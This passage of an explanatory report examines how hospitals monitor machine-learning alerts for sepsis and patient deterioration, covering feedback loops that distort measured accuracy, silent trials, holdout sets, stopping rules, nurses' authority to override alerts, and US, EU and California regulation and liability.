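Looking only at flagged patients whom nobody treated doesn't solve the problem. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses this using the TREWS sepsis alerts from Johns Hopkins, which led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner. Doctors tend to treat the patients who look worst. Suppose they treat 60 of 100 flagged patients, including 34 of the 40 who would deteriorate without treatment. Only 6 of the 40 untreated patients then deteriorate, which gives an estimated positive predictive value of 15%, even further from the true value of 40%.

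The error gets worse if the hospital retrains its model on the new data. Patients with fever and fast breathing now seem to do well because staff rushed to help them, so the new model gives them lower scores and may raise no alert for the next such patient. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. After repeated retraining, the score might settle at 30%, which leads to partial treatment and a real risk of 30%. The prediction is then accurate, but the patient is worse off than with full treatment.

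### When harm looks like accuracy

Predictions that lead doctors to withhold care can mislead in the opposite direction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they are expected to die soon. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

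With invented survival rates and equal numbers of patients in the two groups, the result would be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing | 50% | 30% |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more die within six months. The model's measured accuracy improves because more of the deaths it predicted now happen.

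van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this isn't a freak case. In their simplified setting, if a treatment helps everyone to some degree and a hospital begins to reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the area under the curve never falls. They also prove that a model whose predicted risks match reality both before and after launch has changed nobody's outcome. Both proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that doctors previously treated everyone alike and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals don't meet these conditions exactly, but the proofs are enough to show that steady accuracy isn't evidence of safety.

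Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss a real example from intensive care, where doctors withdraw life support from patients in a coma because of a poor prognosis. The patient dies, as predicted, and nobody can find out whether the prediction was wrong. The San Francisco tool for cancelling night checks has a milder version of this problem, because staff can't find out whether a skipped reading would have been abnormal.

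An additive alert avoids this problem as long as the extra care helps. If the extra care does harm, it can make the model appear more accurate. Suppose staff prevent none of the 40 emergencies among the 100 flagged patients, and their treatment makes 10 of the other 60 deteriorate. The observed positive predictive value rises to 50%. If the kidney alerts did cause the extra deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals, they would have made a model that predicted death look more accurate there. A sudden improvement in accuracy after launch is therefore as much a cause for concern as a decline.

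### Silent mode before launch

Before launch, nobody acts on the alerts, so they can't change the outcomes they predict. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto learned the value of testing at this stage with a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* that the model's area under the curve was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

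The researchers first suspected a difference in the patients, because the new ones were younger and more often had the problem on the right side. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the area under the curve to about 0.85. A retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial, and no child's treatment had depended on the faulty version.

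Running the model in silent mode delays its use in care. With 8 deteriorating patients a day, it takes about 385 patients, or seven weeks, to measure a sensitivity of about 50% to within 5 percentage points. During that time, the model would correctly flag about 190 patients, but clinicians would not see the alerts.

A hospital can justify recording alerts without reporting them during a silent trial because it doesn't yet know whether an alert means danger, and in Toronto the alerts turned out not to. The patients also keep all their existing care. This justification gets weaker the longer a trial runs, so the hospital should fix the trial's length in advance. Hospitals have little guidance on such choices. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials.

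### Hiding some alerts at random after launch

Once staff respond to alerts, the surest way to see what would happen without them is to keep hiding a few at random. In the earlier example, 40% of patients with hidden alerts would deteriorate, compared with 20% with visible alerts. The 40% measures how accurate the model is, and the gap measures how much the response helps. The Yale kidney trial used silent alerts this way, and nobody would have seen the extra deaths without those silent alerts.

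Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a similar group, called a holdout set, for retraining models. Patients in it get no score, and doctors treat them as they would without the model. The hospital has to choose the group deliberately. It can't use patients who had a score and happened to go untreated, for the reason the sepsis example showed.

A hospital needs about 92 hidden alerts to estimate a positive predictive value of 40% to within 10 percentage points. If visible alerts prevent half of the emergencies, about 18 patients will deteriorate because their alerts were hidden.

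Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that a holdout set "appears ethically tenuous", but argue that it confines the harm from poor predictions to a small group, while a model that nobody can safely update gives poor predictions to everyone. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm need only grow with the two-thirds power of the population. Eight times as many patients would mean about four times the harm, or half as much per patient.

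This argument is strong for a model that covers a large population and needs regular updates. It is less convincing for a single hospital with a stable model, and the patient whose alert stayed hidden gains little. A compromise is to hide alerts only for scores just above the threshold, where each alert is least likely to be true. Every alert about the sickest patients would then be shown, though the hospital would learn nothing new about them.

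van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives some clinicians access to the model and others none. That also captures changes in how clinicians treat patients without an alert, but it withholds every alert from the second group's patients.

### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

A hospital that isn't willing to hide any alerts can compare patients on either side of the alert threshold, as Stanford did. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes how the researchers checked this method by repeating the analysis with scores that the software had calculated silently, before launch or on other wards. Nobody had seen an alert for these patients, so those above the threshold should have done no better than those below it, and the researchers found no significant difference.

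The drawback is that the comparison relies on the patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold, only about 950 of nearly 10,000. The estimated effect on deaths was a fall of 0.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.6, so the study doesn't show whether the alerts saved lives.

Any alert threshold separates patients who are almost equally ill, whether or not anyone studies the effect. If the threshold is 65, a patient who scores 65 gets an alert and one who scores 64 does not. Comparing such patients takes nothing from either, which makes it the easiest of these methods to defend and a sensible routine check for a large hospital.

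### Stopping rules

These comparisons protect patients only if somebody has decided in advance what result would end the programme. Such a stopping rule might end it if deaths among patients with visible alerts exceed deaths among those with hidden alerts by a set amount. The rule prevents people who have invested in a system from explaining away bad results.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a hospital tests each month's deaths separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Setting the monthly chance at about 0.4% lowers the yearly chance to about 5%, but a harmful system may then run for months longer before a test detects the harm.

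Choosing what to measure involves a similar tradeoff. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares rules that check a model's average accuracy with rules that also check its accuracy for particular groups of patients. The stricter rules may detect a problem sooner, but an alarm is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that the model was never accurate for some small group.

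Requiring strong evidence of harm before stopping a programme lets patients come to harm while that evidence accumulates, but acting on weaker evidence may end a programme that saves lives. Drug trials tend to require strong evidence because stopping early can deny future patients a useful treatment for years. An alert system is easier to switch back on, so if it only adds care, the hospital can set a limit that requires less evidence of harm, pause the alerts when the figures cross it, and run the system in silent mode for a few weeks to find out why.

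## Who is responsible: clinicians, hospitals and regulators

A safe alert system depends on people who can reject a wrong alert, act without one and switch the system off. Laws and hospital policies usually assign the decision to a clinician, but in practice that clinician may not know why an alert appeared or may need permission to ignore it.

### What a person needs to oversee an alert

Suppose a sepsis alert appears for a woman on a surgical ward. To judge it, her nurse needs to know which readings triggered it, how old they are and how often such alerts are right. The nurse also needs time to examine her, and enough skill to tell an infection from pain or bleeding, which can also raise the pulse rate. If the alert looks wrong, the nurse needs the authority to decline the next step in the protocol, and protection from punishment if a reasonable decision turns out badly.

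Oversight can fail if nurses lack authority, information or protection. Nurses who have authority but no information can only obey alerts or ignore them out of habit. Even when they can see that an alert is wrong, they may follow it if they have no protection for overriding it.

A nurse who is worried about a patient must also be able to call the rapid response team when the software gives no alert, without first explaining why the low score is wrong. Campaigns for a right to override AI mostly concern alerts that staff want to reject, but the freedom to act without an alert protects existing care.

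### Nurses' accounts of sepsis alerts

The best-known complaint comes from Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report in which she described a sepsis alert for one of her patients. She was sure the software had failed to account for his leukaemia. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which carried a risk of infection, and the test was negative for sepsis.

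UC Davis told the newspaper that it recommended the protocol but did not require it. It said a nurse who disagreed should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor, and would face discipline only for something "blatantly against standards of care".

Both accounts may be honest, since a nurse who must contact a doctor before departing from a protocol may well think this means asking permission. A hospital can check whether nurses are free to override the protocol by counting how often they do. At the University of Michigan, about 88% of the hospital stays that the first Epic model flagged did not involve sepsis. If nurses using a model like that almost never decline a step in the protocol, they probably aren't free to override it in practice.

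The negative test does not show that taking blood was a mistake, because infections can kill people with leukaemia quickly and a test may be worth doing even when sepsis is unlikely. The case is better evidence of confusion about authority than of harm from the alert.

Becker's Hospital Review also reports a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said AI had prompted them to make care or staffing choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of these nurses, 17% could override the software, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it. The union campaigns for limits on AI, and the question covered more than alerts, so these figures don't show how common the problem is with sepsis alerts.

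Advisory Board (2024) reports that 40% of nurses at facilities with automated predictions said they couldn't modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. This restriction isn't necessarily a fault, because if nurses could rewrite a score, the hospital would lose track of what the model had predicted. But nurses need somewhere to record their disagreement and the freedom to act on it.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a more worrying case. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and refused, because her kidneys might not clear the fluid and it could collect in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise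 her blood pressure instead.

This is one nurse's recollection, and the hospital would not comment on the case. If it is accurate, the patient avoided the fluids because Hart was willing to defy an instruction and a doctor happened to be within earshot, and a hospital can't rely on either happening.

In the same article, Elven Mitchell, who works on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from the central monitoring team are false. Policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians and that care teams make the decisions. Being right half the time is very good for such a system, but Mitchell's complaint is partly about the time that even accurate alerts take up.

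In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for errors. They drew on focus groups with nurses, and they open with a fictional nurse who can't find anyone able to override the scheduling software. But they cite a National Nurses United survey and the Scientific American article for the point about responsibility, so their report adds little independent evidence about sepsis alerts.

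### Why hospitals make staff respond

Hospitals have good reasons to require a response to alerts. Staff often ignore optional alerts, as nurses did when one hospital automated its early warning score. Nurses also hesitate to call a doctor in case the alarm is false, and a rule requiring the call makes it less awkward.

In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, two hospital doctors debate how alerts affect their work. Brodkin argues that spotting deterioration used to depend on individual vigilance, and that alerts make the response more consistent and leave a record a hospital can learn from. Patel has seen colleagues start antibiotics because an alert suggested infection, and hesitate because they were uncomfortable overriding the system. These are opinions based on experience, but both effects are plausible, and the same rule can cause both.

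Much depends on whether the hospital requires staff to examine or to treat the patient after an alert. Suppose a sepsis model issues 1,000 alerts, 120 of them correct, and clinicians who examine the patients correctly judge 95% of the true alerts and 95% of the false ones.

| | Staff must treat | Staff must look, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis treated | 120 | 114 |
| Patients with sepsis dismissed | 0 | 6 |
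| Patients treated unnecessarily | 880 | 44 |

Compulsory treatment reaches 6 more patients with sepsis and 836 more people without it, or about 139 for each extra true case. If clinicians are right only 80% of the time, that ratio falls to 29. Either ratio might be acceptable for a blood test, but would be hard to justify for antibiotics or large amounts of fluid. A hospital can therefore reasonably make the examination compulsory, and perhaps a low-risk test, while leaving treatment to the clinician. Checking dismissed patients again an hour later would catch some of the six.

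In the right-hand column, clinicians override 842 alerts and are correct 99% of the time. If the hospital punishes them for the six overrides that go badly, they will learn to stop overriding. To protect them, the hospital should judge each decision by what the clinician knew and did at the time.

Requiring a doctor's sign-off adds a second opinion, but it can also delay care or discourage a nurse who is right. It makes the most sense before a risky treatment. In Hart's case, the charge nurse should have needed a doctor's approval to give fluids to a dialysis patient, while Hart should have been free to withhold them and call the doctor immediately.

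### Who answers for the system inside a hospital

Each alert needs a named clinical owner, such as the hospital's lead doctor for sepsis. The owner answers for the threshold, the response and the results. Technical staff can keep the software running, but they can't decide whether an alert is worth 20 minutes of a nurse's time. An owner responsible for checking the thyroid alert in Boston might also have noticed sooner when it began to fail.

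A committee should approve each alert before staff see it. To decide, the committee needs the results from silent mode, the escalation path, an estimate of staff time, the fallback procedure and the stopping rule. It also needs the power to retire alerts, and retiring them is easier if approval expires after a year unless the owner asks to renew it. A hospital with about 200 alerts, like the one in Boston, would have to review about four a week, so it might review low-risk reminders in groups. A useful alert could lapse unnoticed, so staff must know the date on which any alert will stop.

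Incident reports should cover harmful treatment after an alert, correct alerts that staff dismissed, and software failures. The committee should also see the hospital's reviews of patients who deteriorated without an alert.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Hospitals can choose to report safety events without being identified, so that others can learn from their errors. The two organisations planned to add detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification later.

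The Coalition has also developed model cards, which set out a tool's purpose, performance and limits in a standard form. *AB 2575* (2026), a California Assembly legislative analysis, compares them to nutrition labels. The guidance and the cards are useful to a committee, but none of the seven elements requires a hospital to keep existing care in place. A hospital could adopt them all and still cut checks for patients with low scores.

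Nurses should have seats on the committee, since they do most of the work that alerts create. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, told Hagland (2026) in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* that a nurse who specialises in information systems may not be the clinical expert. A hospital that redesigns emergency triage therefore also needs a nurse who works in triage. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told Scientific American that he staffed his team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected.

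In 2023, UC Davis introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, on a cancer ward. Beforehand, Beebe, who is also a union representative, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with managers. The nurses asked how quickly they should respond to the sensor's alerts and got few clear answers, according to Beebe. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The nurses had raised a question that any committee should settle before approving an alert.

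### When the FDA treats an alert as a medical device

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, which according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) had itself replaced one from 2022. Exempt software must meet four criteria:

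1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Most hospital alerts for patient deterioration fail this test. The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the software's reasoning. Its examples of regulated devices include software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and alerts staff, and software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings. The agency may leave alone a tool that estimates someone's long-term risk of heart disease, but it treats the same tool as a priority if it predicts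 an event in the next 24 hours.

The FDA decides which software it should review partly by considering automation bias, in which it includes errors of both commission and omission. It holds that urgency makes the bias worse. The experiment on Australian medical students found no clear sign of this effect, but it didn't reproduce a real emergency. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and it doesn't require hospitals to measure or reduce automation bias on their wards.

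Practice has also lagged behind the guidance. Bayesian Health (2026), which sells a sepsis alert, says that continuous sepsis monitoring tools have historically been outside FDA oversight and that its own was the first the FDA cleared. If so, hospitals had been using other continuous sepsis models, including Epic's, for years without clearance.

The FDA's approach may change again. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to finalise guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

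### The clearance of TREWS

Bayesian Health's product is the commercial version of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system that prompts clinicians to judge whether a flagged patient has sepsis. The FDA cleared it on 30 April for adults in emergency departments and hospitals (FDA, 2026). The company tested it on 7,732 visits to four hospitals, and physicians decided which possible cases were sepsis.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval |
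|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis that it flagged in time | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2% to 84.6% |
| Visits without sepsis that it did not flag | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8% to 90.2% |
| Flags that were right | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0% to 13.2% |

The company aimed for the lower end of the first two intervals to exceed 80%, but the software missed that target for sensitivity. The FDA cleared it anyway, judging from all the evidence that it was substantially equivalent to an earlier product. That product is for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, whereas TREWS monitors everyone, so most TREWS flags will be false even if it works well.

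Calling the flags "in time" is generous, because a flag could count as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after sepsis began. The model also uses orders for drugs and specialist visits, which doctors may have placed because they were already worried. Bayesian Health says the product flags sepsis before clinicians suspect it, but the figures in the clearance don't measure how often that happens.

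The labelled use is narrower than the marketing. Under the label, staff should use the flag together with their own assessment and laboratory results, and it "should not be used as the sole basis" for deciding that a patient has sepsis or is at risk of it. Giving fluids or antibiotics after every flag, without a clinician's assessment, would be hard to reconcile with that label. The company has a plan to monitor the product's performance and report it to users.

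The sepsis software's label gives less protection to patients the software doesn't flag. The FDA's rule for software that prioritises scans makes existing care the default for every case, but the sepsis label has no equivalent provision. The software missed 48 of the 233 visits with sepsis, and the patients it misses depend on the hospital to keep checking them as before.

### Transparency and the EU's rules

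Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required makers of certified health record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's intended use, training data and test results. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed repealing these requirements as part of a wider cut to its rules for such software.

The repeal would affect many hospitals. The California Assembly analysis cites a 2023 survey in which 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those, or about half of all hospitals, got models from the company that supplied their record software. A nurse on a busy shift is unlikely to read such documents, which is a fair argument against making companies write them, but a committee would read them. A hospital that knew Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis in its first model would have had reason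 to test the model before trusting it. Large hospitals may be able to demand the same information by contract, but small ones have less bargaining power.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to describing real oversight. It requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and halt the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover information, skill and authority, but time is at most implied by "support", and neither protects a nurse from punishment for disagreeing.

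These duties are not yet in force. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists directly, such as emergency patient triage. The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices, and so probably to most ward alert software.

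Article 14 of the EU AI Act also helps little when a system issues no alert. A nurse can override an alert, but without one there may be nothing on the screen to override. The article's "safe state" is closer to a safe fallback, but the Act doesn't define it as the care patients had before the system was introduced.

### Is there a legal right to override?

California came close to creating an explicit one in 2026. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575, both bills on clinicians' judgement.

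California's AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently perform clinical functions that require a licence. It is unclear how much the law will change practice. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* reports that spokespeople for the bill's author and the nurses' association gave no example of a current use that the law would ban.

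AB 2575 would have gone further by requiring facilities to tell staff that they could override the software and barring employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding it or relying on it. A coalition that included the state's hospital and medical associations called the bill overly broad and warned that its disclosure, liability and labour provisions would take up clinicians' time. The University of California estimated that the bill would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly for auditing and tracking information from vendors.

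According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), Newsom objected that the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care, and that the "solely based on" test was impractical. Both objections have some force, because whether a nurse was right to ignore an alert is a clinical question, and an employer can usually find a second reason for discipline. But they are reasons to choose a different judge, such as a professional board, and a better test, rather than to leave nurses without protection. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) observes that the state strengthened the requirement for clinicians to keep their judgement but did not enact the proposed protections for those who disagree with the software.

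In October 2025, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a federal bill that would apply nationwide. According to PolicySoup's *Right to Override Act* page, it would require organisations that use clinical AI to train professionals, let them override the AI in good time, and set up a committee that includes non-managerial staff. The bill went to committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

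| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of people | Does it protect existing care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for scan-triage software | In force | Radiologists still read every scan | Yes |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Final, not binding | Clinicians can review the reasoning, or the software is a device | No |
| TREWS label | Cleared in April 2026 | Clinicians don't rely on the flag alone | Only against treatment based on a flag alone |
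| US record-software transparency | In force since 2025, repeal proposed | Users can see how a tool works | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | People can override and stop the system | Only through the safe stop |
| California AB 1979 | Starts January 2027 | Clinicians keep independent judgement | Judgement, but not scheduled checks |
| California AB 2575 | Vetoed | Would have protected overrides | – |
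| Right to Override Act | In committee | Would require override policies | – |

Apart from the rule for scans, these measures mainly require a capable human somewhere in the process. A hospital could probably comply with all of them and still halve the night checks for patients with low scores, if a clinician approved the change.

### Who pays when the alert or the clinician is wrong

American negligence law requires clinicians, roughly, to do what a reasonably careful clinician would do in the same situation. They can therefore face a claim whether or not they follow an alert. If a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis alert and the patient dies, the family can point to the warning on the screen. The doctor can reply that nearly nine in ten such alerts are false and that the patient looked well. If the doctor follows a wrong alert and the treatment harms the patient, the family can argue that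 the bedside evidence contradicted the alert. The doctor can reply that the hospital's protocol called for treatment.

A clinician who fears a lawsuit has a reason to treat when an alert fires, even if the patient would be better off without treatment. Dismissing the alert leaves a timestamped record, and if the dismissal was wrong, the patient may die. Unneeded antibiotics usually do less visible harm, and the patient may never learn that they were unnecessary.

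Hospitals and software companies can also try to shift blame to the clinician. They can argue, for example, that the failure to override the alert was a superseding cause, meaning a later act so important that it breaks the link between an earlier fault and the harm. If Hart had given the fluids and his patient's lungs had filled, the company could have argued that any competent nurse would have noticed the dialysis catheter.

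AB 2575 would have barred those who develop, modify, select or deploy such software from using that defence. A patient would still have had to prove the rest of the case, so the bill would not have made them automatically liable. As Nonalgorithmic points out, Newsom's veto message did not discuss this provision, so his view of it is unknown.

The case for the ban is that clinicians often have little control over what goes wrong. The company trains the model, and the hospital sets the threshold, writes the protocol and decides how many nurses are on duty. If both can blame the nurse, neither has much reason to reduce false alerts. The case against it is that a clinician can notice things the software doesn't detect, and may be the only person able to stop an error in time. A company that has to pay for a doctor's obvious carelessness may also charge more or stop selling a useful tool.

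A fairer approach would divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. A nurse who was free to disagree and had time to examine the patient should bear more of it than one who needed permission to disagree and had six other patients. The company should bear more if it hid a known weakness, and the hospital should bear more if it made treatment compulsory. This would be harder to apply than a flat ban on one defence, because a court would have to investigate staffing and unwritten rules, but it would give hospitals a reason to ensure that staff can use their right to override in practice. A warning that the flag is not the "sole basis" for a decision should not be enough to shift all the blame to bedside staff.

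Courts may also have to decide whether a doctor who misses a condition such as sepsis is excused because the software gave no alert. If they accept that excuse, the standard of care will fall for every patient whom the software misses. Under the additive rule, the doctor owes a patient without an alert the same care as before the hospital bought the system, and the hospital has to leave enough staff and time to provide it.
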